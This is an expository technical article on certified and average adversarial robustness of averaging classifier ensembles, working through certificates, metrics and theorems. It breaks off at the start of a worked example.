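# Average and pointwise robustness of classifier ensembles

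## Robustness at one input and robustness over many

A classifier ensemble combines several trained classifiers, its members, into one. Its robustness is how far someone can alter an input before the predicted class changes, and researchers measure it either at one input or as an average over many. Petrov, Eiras and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certifying Ensembles* that an ensemble may be less robust at every input than the most robust member for that input, and still be more robust on average than any single member, because the most robust member may change from input to input.

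### Pointwise robustness, true and provable

A classifier takes an input x, such as an image represented as a list of pixel values, and returns a list of scores f(x), one for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. If a photograph scores 0.7 for "horse", 0.2 for "deer" and 0.1 for "dog", the classifier predicts "horse". The prediction gap is the highest score minus the second highest, which here is 0.5.

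Neural networks that do well on ordinary images often fail on images that someone has deliberately altered slightly. Studying these failures requires a definition of "slightly". An allowed perturbation is a change δ, added to the image x, whose size ‖δ‖ is at most ε. Size usually means either the largest change to any one pixel or the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a Euclidean length of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

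The term "pointwise robustness" comes from Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*. They say that f is (x, ε)-robust if every point within distance ε of x gets the same label as x, and they define the pointwise robustness of f at x as

ρ(f, x) = inf { ε ≥ 0 : f is not (x, ε)-robust }.

Pointwise robustness at x is the distance from x to the nearest input where the prediction differs. They used the largest change to any pixel as the distance, but the definition works with any distance. This is a worst-case quantity, so if a classifier tolerates large changes in thousands of directions but only a tiny one in a single direction, that single direction determines its robustness at x.

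For a linear classifier with two classes, which predicts according to the sign of w·x + b, the distance is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. With w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 1), the distance is 8/5, or 1.6. Deep networks have no such formula. Deciding whether a standard network is robust at a given radius is NP-complete, and when Cohen and colleagues surveyed the exact methods in 2019, none had scaled beyond networks of moderate size. Most work therefore computes a lower bound on the distance instead.

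That lower bound comes from a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation smaller than a stated size, the certified radius, changes the prediction at x. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020), a paper on training classifiers to have large certified radii, distinguishes the robust radius R, which is the true distance, from the certified radius CR, which is the distance a given method can prove. It is always true that 0 ≤ CR ≤ R. A successful attack gives an upper bound on R. For example, if an attack of size 0.6 succeeds, R is at most 0.6.

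Certificates can rank two classifiers in the wrong order. Suppose one has a true radius of 0.9 but a provable radius of 0.3, and another has a true radius of 0.5 and a provable radius of 0.4. The second has the larger certificate, although the first is more robust. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in certificates, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) call robustness and certifiability logically independent, because a network may be very hard to fool without anyone being able to prove it, and a linear classifier is trivial to certify even when its margins are so thin that the certificates are worthless. If an ensemble has smaller certificates than its members, this is therefore evidence about their true robustness only to the extent that the certificates fall short of the true radii by similar amounts.

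The ensembles in question are mostly averaging ensembles. Given members f₁, …, f_N, an averaging ensemble has the scores

g(x) = Σ aⱼ fⱼ(x), with every aⱼ ≥ 0 and Σ aⱼ = 1,

and predicts the class with the highest average score. The weights are the same for all inputs, and most often all equal 1/N. If a second member gives the horse photograph the scores 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the equal-weight ensemble's scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with a gap of 0.3. Since g is a classifier with class scores like any other, every definition above applies to it unchanged.

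### Two ways to compute a certified radius

One common certificate needs only the prediction gap and a bound on how fast the scores can move. A score has Lipschitz constant L if changing the input by ‖δ‖ never changes the score by more than L‖δ‖. Suppose every class score has the same constant L. After a perturbation δ, the top score has fallen by at most L‖δ‖ and the runner-up has risen by at most L‖δ‖, so the gap has shrunk by at most 2L‖δ‖. The prediction must hold as long as ‖δ‖ is below

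gap / (2L).

With L = 2, the first classifier's gap of 0.5 on the horse photograph certifies a radius of 0.125. At that distance, the score for "horse" could fall from 0.7 to 0.45 and the score for "deer" could rise from 0.2 to 0.45, so the two would tie.

The argument covers the worst case, in which one score falls as fast as it can while the other rises as fast as it can. Often this does not happen. Petrov and colleagues give a one-dimensional example with two scores that both rise, with slopes of 0.1 and 0.3 up to x = 3 and slopes of 1.1 and 1.3 after it. At x = 2 the gap is 0.2. The largest slope is 1.3, so the formula certifies a radius of 0.2/2.6, or about 0.077. The scores do not cross until x = 3, so the true radius is 1, thirteen times the certified one.

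Papers also define L differently. In the formula above, L bounds the change in each class score separately. Brau and colleagues use L to bound the change in the whole list of scores, which is a stronger condition for the same L, and their radius for Euclidean distance is gap / (√2·L). With a gap of 0.5 and L = 2, the certified radius is then 0.177 rather than 0.125. Both values are correct, but they are not directly comparable.

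This certificate also applies to ensembles that average their members' scores. If every member's scores have Lipschitz constant L, then so do the ensemble's, because a weighted average cannot change faster than its fastest-changing member. With L shared, comparing certified radii reduces to comparing gaps, which makes simple theorems about ensembles possible. But when members' scores rise and fall in different places, their average may change much more slowly than L allows, and the shared constant then understates the ensemble's robustness by more than it understates a member's.

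The other certificate comes from randomized smoothing, and here Cohen and colleagues supplied the standard formula. Start with any base classifier. To classify x, make many copies of it, add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, run the base classifier on all of them, and predict the class that comes up most often. Let pA be the probability of that class under the noise and pB the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier's prediction is then constant within the Euclidean radius

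R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations: Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.8) is about 0.84. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.8 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (0.84 + 1.28), or about 0.53.

Why should noise probabilities at x reveal anything about other points? Take the case of two classes. Shifting the input by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. All one knows is that the base classifier gives the winning class on a share pA of the original cloud, so one looks for the base classifier, among all those that fit this fact, which does worst on the shifted cloud. It turns out to be a linear one whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. Its winning share after the shift is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), and this stays above one half exactly while

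‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(pA).

With the numbers above, a shift of 0.25 leaves the winning class with at least 63 per cent of the votes, and the guarantee holds for shifts smaller than 0.42. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be certified from the class probabilities alone. If the base classifier is linear, the certified radius equals the true one.

Many studies use the two-class form even when there are many classes, by treating all the losing classes as one. It never gives a larger value than the general form, since pB cannot exceed 1 − pA. In the example, it gives 0.42 instead of 0.53. It also gives no guarantee when pA is below one half. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) explains why researchers accept these limits. The general form needs reliable bounds on several class probabilities at once, and with the 1,000 classes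 of ImageNet, a large image collection, the usual statistical correction makes each of those bounds much looser.

Sampling also limits the certified radius, however robust the classifier is. Cohen and colleagues drew 100,000 noisy copies of each input and allowed a 0.1 per cent chance of error. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, one can conclude only that pA is very close to 1, so the radius is at most about 3.8σ, or about 0.95 for σ = 0.25.

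### Summaries over a distribution

Anyone choosing between two classifiers wants a single measure of robustness over the whole range of inputs the classifiers will receive, but there is no agreed way to get one. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition*, found several incompatible definitions of "global" robustness in use. Average robustness, the mean of a pointwise measure over a distribution of inputs, is the simplest, but it also has several versions.

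One can average either the prediction gap or the certified radius. The average certified radius (ACR) of Zhai and colleagues is the mean certified radius over a test set, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. Certified accuracy at a radius r is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. The ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against r, because each correctly classified input adds a strip to that area. In a test set of n inputs, an input with radius 0.4 adds a strip of length 0.4 and height 1/n.

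Adversarial risk brings in an attacker explicitly. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, write it as

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over allowed δ of loss(f(x + δ), y) ],

the expected loss when an attacker picks the most damaging allowed change to each input x, whose correct class is y. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this is the share of inputs on which the attacker can force or leave an error. Certificates can only understate robustness, so one minus the certified accuracy at ε is an upper limit on the adversarial risk at ε.

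These summaries can rank the same two classifiers in opposite orders. Here are five invented inputs with their certified radii. Classifier B misclassifies the last input.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Input 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Input 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Input 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Input 5 | 0.4 | 0.6 (wrong class) |
| Mean radius, any prediction | 0.40 | 0.50 |
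| ACR | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Certified accuracy at 0.3 | 100% | 40% |
| Certified accuracy at 0.5 | 0% | 40% |

B has the larger mean radius, but A has the larger ACR. A is far better against an attacker limited to 0.3, but it has no guarantees at a limit of 0.5. If the certificates equal the true radii, adversarial risk at a limit of 0.3 is 0 per cent for A and 60 per cent for B. At a limit of 0.5, it is 100 per cent for A and still 60 per cent for B. If all the scores have L = 0.5, each gap equals the corresponding radius, so B also has the larger mean gap.

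The certified accuracy curves of real classifiers can also cross. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Zhai and colleagues compared their training method with an earlier one by Salman and colleagues, both at σ = 0.25. Zhai and colleagues' method had higher certified accuracy at radius 0.25 (71 per cent against 67) but lower at radius 0.75 (43 against 47), and its ACR was 0.556 against 0.538. The same results show a larger contrast at σ = 0.50, between Salman and colleagues' model and one trained with Cohen and colleagues' simpler method. The simpler method's model classified 65 per cent of unaltered images correctly and had an ACR of 0.491, while Salman and colleagues' model classified only 50 per cent correctly but had an ACR of 0.709. Zhai and colleagues adopted the ACR because such curves cross, though a single number also has weaknesses.

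Mean gap and mean radius can rank two classifiers differently even when every prediction is correct. With a shared Lipschitz constant, the radius is proportional to the gap, so both means give the same ranking. The smoothing radius, however, grows at an increasing rate as pA nears 1. Take two inputs, two classes and σ = 1. A classifier with pA = 0.80 on both inputs has a mean gap of 0.60 and a mean radius of 0.84. One with pA = 0.99 and 0.55 has a smaller mean gap, 0.54, but a much larger mean radius, 1.23. Researchers may therefore reach different conclusions from the same predictions depending on whether they average gaps or smoothing radii.

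Some authors prefer not to use the mean over all inputs. Bastani and colleagues use adversarial frequency, the share of inputs whose pointwise robustness is at most ε, and adversarial severity, the mean pointwise robustness over those inputs. One network may fail on many inputs but only under changes close to ε in size, while another fails on few inputs but under very small changes. They consider frequency usually more important. Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier*, distrust both the mean radius and the smallest radius in the dataset. Deleting one image can change the smallest radius, and the mean depends on how many test images happen to lie near a class boundary.

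### "Average-case" robustness, and stable errors

The phrase "average-case robustness" often describes robustness at a single input rather than an average over many inputs. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2024) uses it for the probability that adding random noise to one fixed input leaves the prediction unchanged. The paper compares two hypothetical images, one with correct predictions on 99 per cent of its neighbourhood and the other on 1 per cent. An attacker can succeed on both, so a yes-or-no test of adversarial robustness gives the same result for each, although the second is clearly more vulnerable.

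The numbers on the two scales can differ greatly. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 values, and Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 on each of them has a typical Euclidean length of about 28. A linear classifier may keep its prediction for 80 per cent of such noise samples and still change it under a well-chosen perturbation of length 0.43. Randomized smoothing connects the two quantities by building a new, smoothed classifier and using the base classifier's behaviour under noise to derive a worst-case guarantee for the smoothed one.

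Wang and colleagues, in their work on statistical robustness, average over the noise and the inputs together. For reading medical scans from imperfect machines, they would prefer a network that withstands 95 per cent of random disturbances overall to one that no attacker can fool on 80 per cent of scans but that ordinary noise often fools on the rest. This preference is sensible if the danger is a noisy scanner, but it doesn't help against a deliberate attacker. By contrast, average robustness in the sense used in the puzzle about ensembles keeps the worst case at each input and averages only across inputs.

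Pointwise robustness can also be confused with correctness. Bastani and colleagues' definition and the two radius formulas concern only whether the prediction changes, regardless of whether it was correct. Brau and colleagues note that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A classifier that calls every image a horse has unlimited pointwise robustness everywhere. Petrov and colleagues give a more realistic example from ImageNet, in which three classifiers put a photograph of an overskirt in three different wrong classes. The smallest of the three prediction gaps was still 0.21. A wrong prediction does not improve ACR, certified accuracy or adversarial risk, however stable it is.

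The choice of metric matters for ensembles because averaging the members' outputs can change which inputs are classified correctly. Suppose every member mislabels an image with a certified radius of 0.6, and the ensemble labels it correctly with a radius of 0.1. The ensemble scores 0.5 lower than its members on that image if the metric counts the radius of any prediction, but 0.1 higher under ACR, which counts a mislabeled image as 0.

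## Theory for one input: when averaging classifiers helps or hurts

At a single input, an averaging ensemble can be more robust than all of its members, less robust than all of them, or somewhere in between. Petrov and colleagues worked out when each case can happen, which depends mainly on whether the members agree on the most likely class and the runner-up. Earlier papers had given reasons why ensembles should help but had not shown by how much, especially when the members are already robust.

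### Certificates that keep the direction of change

The certificate gap / (2L) uses only the largest size that the scores' slopes can reach. Petrov and colleagues also keep the directions. They gather all the gradients that a function h takes anywhere into a set S, where a gradient is the list of h's slopes along each input coordinate. They call h S-Lipschitz if, for every x and δ,

h(x + δ) − h(x) ≤ ρ(δ), where ρ(δ) is the largest value of s·δ for any s in S.

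So ρ(δ) is the most that h could rise over the step δ. If S consists of all vectors of length at most L, this bound is the ordinary Lipschitz condition.

To certify a prediction, let h be a rival class's score minus the top class's score. The rival can tie the top class only if h rises by at least the top class's lead at x. A change δ is therefore safe if, for every rival, ρ(δ) is no larger than that lead. The certificate Q is the set of safe changes, and it may be asymmetric.

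For example, let class 1 have the score x − 1 and class 2 the score 1 − x. At x = −1, class 2 leads by 4. Both scores have L = 1, so the ordinary certificate covers changes from −2 to 2. But class 2's lead shrinks only when x increases, so the S-certificate covers every increase up to 2 and every decrease, which is the whole region where class 2 wins. Accounting for direction also helps when two scores rise together. In the earlier example, gap / (2L) certified a distance of only 0.077 when the true distance was 1. The difference between the scores there has a slope of 0.2 everywhere, so the S-certificate certifies the full distance.

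### Gain, loss and the ground between

For an ensemble with certificate Q_g and two members with certificates Q₁ and Q₂, Petrov and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- **Gain over the best member:** Q_g contains everything in Q₁ and Q₂, and more.
- **In between:** Q_g contains every change that both members certify, and none that neither certifies.
- **Loss below the worst member:** Q_g covers only part of what both members certify.

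If all members are equally smooth, the ensemble gains when its gap is larger than every member's, and does worse than the worst member when its gap is smaller than every member's. Members are often equally smooth. Randomized smoothing with the same σ gives every member the same Lipschitz constant, √(2/π)/σ for Euclidean distance. *Boosting Certified ℓ∞ Robustness with EMA Method and Ensemble Model* (2021) averages networks that all have a Lipschitz constant of 1.

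### Members that agree on the top two classes

Suppose equally smooth members all rank "horse" first and "deer" second. The ensemble must rank them the same way, and its gap is

Σ aⱼ (score of horse in member j − score of deer in member j),

which is the weighted mean of the members' gaps. A weighted mean can't exceed the largest of its terms or fall below the smallest, so the ensemble lies in between. One might have expected agreement to make an ensemble more robust, and Petrov and colleagues consider this kind of agreement likely when there are few members and their training is similar.

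Their Theorem 4 extends the result to members that differ in smoothness, provided that within each member one set S covers the gradients of all the classes. Write ρⱼ(δ) for the most that member j's gap could shrink under δ, and rⱼ for the gap itself. The ensemble certifies δ when

a₁ρ₁(δ) + a₂ρ₂(δ) ≤ a₁r₁ + a₂r₂.

If both members certify δ, then ρ₁ ≤ r₁ and ρ₂ ≤ r₂, so the inequality holds. If neither does, both inequalities fail, and so does their weighted sum.

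In one of Petrov and colleagues' examples, a member with a gap of 1 and L = 0.5 has a certified radius of 1, and a member with a gap of 0.75 and L = 0.2 has a radius of 1.875. Equal weights give an ensemble radius of 0.875/0.7 = 1.25. This is below the midpoint of 1.44 because the ensemble's radius averages the members' radii in proportion to aⱼLⱼ, which gives more weight to the member with the larger L. At this input, the second member alone has a larger certified radius than any mix of the two.

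Claims that ensembles "increase robustness" are sometimes compatible with this theorem. *Dynamic Optimizations of LLM Ensembles with Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) makes such a claim for combinations of language models, using a bound based on the prediction gap and assuming that every model has the same top class and runner-up. It correctly concludes that combining a weak model with another can give more robustness than the weak model had, but the stronger model alone might be more robust than the combination.

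The ensemble's certified region lies in between those of its members (Theorem 4), but its certified radius can be larger than either member's, because pointwise robustness is a distance in the worst direction. Suppose one member's certificate is an ellipse that extends 3 units left and right but only 1 up and down, and the other's is the same ellipse turned by 90 degrees. Each member has a certified radius of 1. With equal gaps and equal weights, the ensemble's certificate extends 1.5 units along both axes and 1.34 along the diagonals, where it is narrowest, so its certified radius is about a third larger than either member's. Petrov and colleagues recognise that averaging can balance certificates in this way. The members must have different weak directions, and a certificate based on a single Lipschitz constant can't represent that difference.

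### Members that agree only on the top class

Different runners-up make a gain possible even when all the members are equally smooth. Here are two members that both choose class A:

| | Class A | Class B | Class C | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Member 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| Equal-weight ensemble | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Averaging the two members' scores leaves the top class's score unchanged but lowers the highest competing score, because the members have different runner-up classes. The gap between the ensemble's top two scores, and with it the certified radius, is two and a half times that of either member.

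Proposition 5 shows that the ensemble cannot be less robust than its worst member in this case. The ensemble's top score is the weighted mean of the members' top scores, and no member gives the ensemble's second-place class more than that member's own second-highest score. The gap between the ensemble's top two scores is therefore at least the weighted mean of the members' gaps, which is a stronger result than the proposition states. Proposition 6 extends the guarantee to members of any smoothness. If both members are certified against a change to the input, no rival class can catch up with the top class in either member, so none can in their average.

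Averaging members with different runners-up doesn't guarantee a larger gap than the best member has alone. If member 2 is replaced with a more confident one that scores 0.8, 0.05 and 0.15, the average is 0.65, 0.225 and 0.125, with a gap of 0.425. This is above the mean of the two members' gaps, 0.375, but far below the new member's gap of 0.65.

Proposition 8 gives sufficient conditions for a gain with two members. The members must share the top class, have different runners-up, and give all other classes low scores. Each must also give the other's runner-up a low enough score. If the members are equally smooth, this means that member 1's lead over member 2's runner-up must exceed member 2's gap, and vice versa. In the table, both leads are 0.4 and both gaps are 0.1, so the condition holds easily. When member 2 is the more confident member, member 1's lead over class C is still 0.4 but would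 have to exceed 0.65, and no choice of weights beats member 2 alone.

Petrov and colleagues call these conditions restrictive and think classifiers are unlikely to meet them without special training. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, had already proposed training of roughly this kind. For each training image, they take every member's scores, leave out the correct class, and reward the ensemble when the remaining lists of scores point in different directions. Their measure of diversity is the determinant

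det(MᵀM),

where the columns of M are those lists, scaled to length 1. It equals 1 when no two members give weight to the same wrong class, and 0 when two members rank the wrong classes in identical proportions. Proposition 8 supplies a reason why this should help, though only where the members already agree on the correct class.

### A ceiling on the gain

How large can a gain be? Let r be the largest gap of any member at x and K the number of classes. If the scores are probabilities, so that they are never negative and sum to 1, Proposition 3 says that the ensemble's gap is at most

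r + (1 − r)/2 − (1 − r)/(2(K − 1)).

A member's top two scores sum to at most 1 and differ by at most r, so its top score is at most (1 + r)/2. The ensemble's top score is an average, so it can't exceed this bound either. That leaves at least (1 − r)/2 for the other K − 1 classes, and the highest score among them is at least an equal share, (1 − r)/(2(K − 1)). Subtracting that share from (1 + r)/2 gives the formula.

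With K = 2 the last two terms cancel, leaving r. Averaging can't increase the gap beyond the best member's in this case because, with only one rival class, the members can't have different runners-up. With K = 10 and r = 0.8, the ceiling is 0.8 + 0.1 − 0.2/18, or about 0.889. An ensemble needs nine members to reach it, each giving 0.9 to the same top class and 0.1 to a different runner-up. Two such members reach only 0.85. With ten classes and r = 0.1, the ceiling is 0.5, five times the best member's gap. The possible gain shrinks to zero as r approaches 1, so averaging can help most when the members' gaps are small.

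Petrov and colleagues drew random scores for 1,000 ensembles of two to four members. Most stayed far below the ceiling, even with the weights that maximised the ensemble's gap at that input. With equal weights, only a handful had a larger gap than their best member, and 43.2 per cent had a smaller gap than their worst member. Random scores disagree about the top class much more often than trained classifiers do, so the 43.2 per cent figure is a poor guide to real ensembles.

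Proposition 7 sets a similar limit on the certified radius for two members that share a top class but differ in smoothness. The limit is tight when both members have large gaps and their smoothness varies little between pairs of classes. Petrov and colleagues expect robust classifiers to meet both conditions.

A similar pattern appears in work on attackers who flip labels in the training data. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) studies ensembles whose members each learn from a separate part of the data. On the MNIST handwritten digits, an ensemble with 12 parts could be certified against 356 flipped labels, and one with 1,200 parts against only 82. A single model trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than the corresponding ensemble. The paper associates the decline with members that are already robust.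 These results don't confirm the earlier pattern, because adding members to such an ensemble also leaves each one with less data.

The ceiling applies to gaps but not to smoothing radii, which depend nonlinearly on the class probabilities. Averaging the class probabilities of smoothed members gives the same probabilities as picking a member at random for each noisy copy, so the radius formula of Cohen and colleagues still applies. In the nine-member example, pA stays at 0.9 while pB falls from 0.1 to 0.011. The radius rises by 39 per cent, from 1.28σ to 1.78σ, though the gap rises by only 11 per cent. The simpler two-class form of the formula, σΦ⁻¹(pA), gives no gain because it depends only on the top probability, which averaging can't raise above the highest member's. Under that form, an ensemble that averages smoothed members never has a larger radius than its best member at any input,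 regardless of the number of classes.

### Members that disagree on the top class

If the members' top classes differ, some choice of weights leaves the ensemble with no certificate (Proposition 4). The proof uses two members with different top classes and gives any others zero weight. When one of the two has all the weight, the ensemble predicts that member's class. As the weight shifts gradually to the other, the prediction must switch at some point. At the switch, two classes tie, so the gap is zero and x lies on the ensemble's decision boundary.

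| | Class A | Class B | Class C | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Member 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Equal-weight ensemble | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0 |

When only two classes are in contention, the tie occurs where member 1's weight is r₂/(r₁ + r₂). If member 1 scored 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, its gap would be 0.5 and the tie would occur at a weight of 0.375. The proposition guarantees only that such weights exist. With the same weights for all inputs, an exact tie at any given input would be a coincidence.

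Near-ties do occur. Petrov and colleagues found a CIFAR-10 image on which six smoothed networks were split between "horse" and "deer". The networks' gaps averaged 0.19 and the smallest was 0.09, but the ensemble's gap was 0.0069. They suspect that people would also hesitate over this image, and that changing a few pixels might sway them. On this view, the ensemble's small gap accurately reflects the image's ambiguity, and the individual networks were overconfident.

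Disagreement can also produce a gain. Suppose one member gives three classes scores of 0.52, 0.48 and 0, and another gives them 0, 0.48 and 0.52. Each member has a gap of 0.04 between its top two scores. The average is 0.26, 0.48 and 0.26, so the ensemble predicts the class that both members ranked second, with a gap of 0.22. Petrov and colleagues list this as one source of gain. It requires members that are nearly undecided between their top two classes, so it is of little use when the members are already robust.

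Other ways of combining members require less agreement. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a majority vote is robust at an input if a majority of the models give the same verdict there and each keeps it throughout the neighbourhood. An average lacks this guarantee because one member can outweigh the majority. If two members score 0.55 against 0.45 for a class and a third scores 0 against 1, the average is about 0.37 against 0.63. Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, use the geometric median of the members' score lists, the point with the smallest total distance to all the lists, because a few extreme members can't move it far. They found that it worked better at small radii, where the members are confident and consistent, but that a weighted average favouring members with higher certified accuracy worked better at large radii.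 Neither rule resolves an even split like the one between "horse" and "deer".

### What carries over to true robustness

These theorems compare certificates rather than true radii, and Petrov and colleagues accept that other methods might certify more. This limitation affects some of the results much more than others.

The guarantee that averaging won't reduce the radius below the worst member's doesn't depend on certificates. Bui, Le and colleagues (2021) proved a version of it for actual predictions in *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness*. If two members classify x correctly, their equal-weight average is correct at every nearby point where both members are correct, because a class with the highest score in both members also has the highest average score. The ensemble's true radius is therefore at least the smaller of the members'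 true radii whenever they agree at x. The collapse to zero also happens to the true radius, since a tie at x puts the decision boundary there.

The limits on gains apply to certified radii, and averaging can increase the true radius by more. Suppose inputs are numbers between −4 and 4 and there are two classes. Member 1 gives them the scores 0.6 − 0.1x and 0.4 + 0.1x, and member 2 gives them 0.6 + 0.1x and 0.4 − 0.1x. At x = 0 both members have a gap of 0.2 and L = 0.1, so each has a certified radius of 1. These certificates are exact, because member 1 changes its prediction at x = 1 and member 2 at x = −1. The ensemble's scores are 0.6 and 0.4 everywhere, so its prediction never changes. Yet gap / (2L) still certifies only a radius of 1, and the ceiling for two classes allows no gain. The ceiling limits the gap, which determines the true radius only if averaging leaves the slopes as steep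 as before.

The S-Lipschitz framework can handle this example if it keeps the direction in which each member's gap shrinks. The two gaps have slopes of −0.2 and +0.2, which average to 0, so the certificate covers every input. Theorem 4 doesn't apply to this finer certificate because it assumes a single set of gradients for all of a member's classes. The result that there is no gain when the top two classes agree is therefore limited to a coarser kind of certificate, though that kind is the most often used.

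An ensemble can have a loose certificate even when its members' certificates are exact. Brau and colleagues describe signed distance classifiers, whose score equals the distance to the decision boundary, so the certificate is exact. Each score has a gradient of length 1, but the average of two scores has a shorter gradient wherever their gradients point in different directions, and the certificate then understates the distance. Smoothing certificates are also somewhat loose, since Delattre and colleagues derive larger radii for base classifiers that are Lipschitz.

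Does such cancellation happen in trained networks? Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh (2019), in *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble*, built a method around it. Within the allowed region, they bound each member's lead for the correct class from below by a linear function c + ℓ·δ. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the worst case is

c − ε‖ℓ‖₁,

where ‖ℓ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of ℓ's entries. For an ensemble, they average the ℓ's before taking the norm, so that entries with opposite signs cancel. The ensemble's guaranteed lead is then at least the weighted mean of the members' leads, and it can exceed all of them.

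They trained five CIFAR-10 networks, each on a different random 80 per cent of the pixels. The share of test images without a certificate was between 54.7 and 55.1 per cent for the single networks and 53.6 per cent for their plain average. In the same experiment on MNIST, the average did worse than the best member, 43.9 per cent against 43.0. Cancellation is therefore real, but its effect in these networks was small. The method may have missed some of it, because Zhang and colleagues chose their optimised weights without the images on which every member's guaranteed lead was negative, believing no ensemble could help there. That belief is wrong, because with changes of up to 1.2, the two mirror-image members above both have a negative guaranteed lead and their average has a positive one.

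### The price in accuracy

Petrov and colleagues point out that the condition that prevents losses also prevents the ensemble from correcting mistakes, because if all the members predict the same class at x, the ensemble predicts it too. If the members agreed at every input, they and the ensemble would all have the same accuracy. People usually build ensembles to gain accuracy, so enforcing agreement everywhere would remove the main reason for having one. Petrov and colleagues see this as another instance of a known conflict between robustness and accuracy.

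The conflict is milder than it sounds because agreement is a condition on each input separately. An ensemble can be protected on easy inputs and still correct mistakes on hard ones. Agreement is also sufficient for this protection but not necessary. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) mixes a robust classifier with a more accurate but fragile one, and proves that the mixture stays robust wherever the robust member is correct by a large enough margin. For example, if the scores are probabilities and the robust member has a weight of 0.8, the fragile member can reduce the correct class's lead by at most 0.2. The prediction is therefore secure if the robust member's own lead is more than 0.25 throughout the neighbourhood. Where that lead is smaller, the accurate member can change the prediction.

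How serious a loss is also depends on whether wrong predictions count as robust. Suppose one member correctly scores three classes 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another wrongly scores them 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Their average, 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, is correct with a gap of 0.05, which is smaller than the members' gaps of 0.3 and 0.2. But if a wrong prediction counts as zero, as it does in the average certified radius, the wrong member scores 0 and the ensemble lies between the two members. In general, with such a measure, an averaging ensemble may score below its best member at an input but never below its worst. Its gap can be smaller than every member's only if the members have different top classes, and then at least one member is wrong and scores zero.

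## How an ensemble can lose at every input and win on average

The theorems for a single input compare an ensemble with its members at that input, but choosing one classifier to use everywhere requires a comparison over all inputs. Petrov and colleagues remark that an ensemble can lose at every input to the member that is best there and still win on average. They give no example or proof, but both take only short calculations.

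### A different best member at each input

Two statements about an ensemble sound almost the same:

- At every input, some member is more robust than the ensemble.
- Some member is more robust than the ensemble at every input.

If a single member beats the ensemble at every input, that member also has the higher average under any distribution of inputs. But if the best member changes from input to input, the ensemble can still have the highest average, because a member that is best at some inputs may be very weak at others. Similarly, a decathlete who finishes second in every event, each time behind a different specialist, can still win on total points.

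Write Rⱼ(x) for member j's certified radius at x, R_g(x) for the ensemble's, and E for the average over inputs. At every x, the largest of the members' radii is at least as large as the radius of any given member k. Averaging both sides gives

E[maxⱼ Rⱼ(x)] ≥ maxₖ E[Rₖ(x)].

On the left is the mean of the per-input best, and on the right is the average of the best single member. They are equal only if one member is best, or tied for best, at practically every input. Otherwise there is room between them, and an ensemble whose average falls in that room beats every member on average. This happens exactly when

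E[maxⱼ Rⱼ(x) − R_g(x)] < E[maxⱼ Rⱼ(x)] − maxₖ E[Rₖ(x)],

that is, when the ensemble's average shortfall below the per-input best is smaller than the room.

Researchers who choose algorithms for hard computing problems have names for these quantities. The survey *Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018) calls a hypothetical selector that always picks the best algorithm for each problem the "virtual best solver", and the algorithm that performs best overall the "single best solver". It rates a selection method by the fraction of the performance gap between these two solvers that the method closes.

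*A DEEP analysis of the META-DES framework for dynamic selection* (2015) describes five simple linear classifiers, the best of which classified 53.5 per cent of inputs correctly on an artificial two-class problem. At least one of the five was right on 99.5 per cent of the test inputs. But five independent coin tosses would include a right answer about 97 per cent of the time, so guessing can explain most of the difference between the two figures.

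*It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (2023) applies several certification methods to a single model and keeps the largest radius at each input. This takes little extra computation because all the methods can reuse the same noisy samples. The largest radius is as valid as the others because every method certifies the same prediction by the same classifier. In an ensemble, the largest radius may belong to different members at different inputs, and neither a single member nor a fixed average of them has that radius everywhere.

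### A worked example

Take three classes, two equally likely inputs x₁ and x₂, and two members with equal weights. Every score has the Lipschitz constant L = 0.5, so that each certified radius, gap / (2L), equals the gap. These are the scores at x₁:

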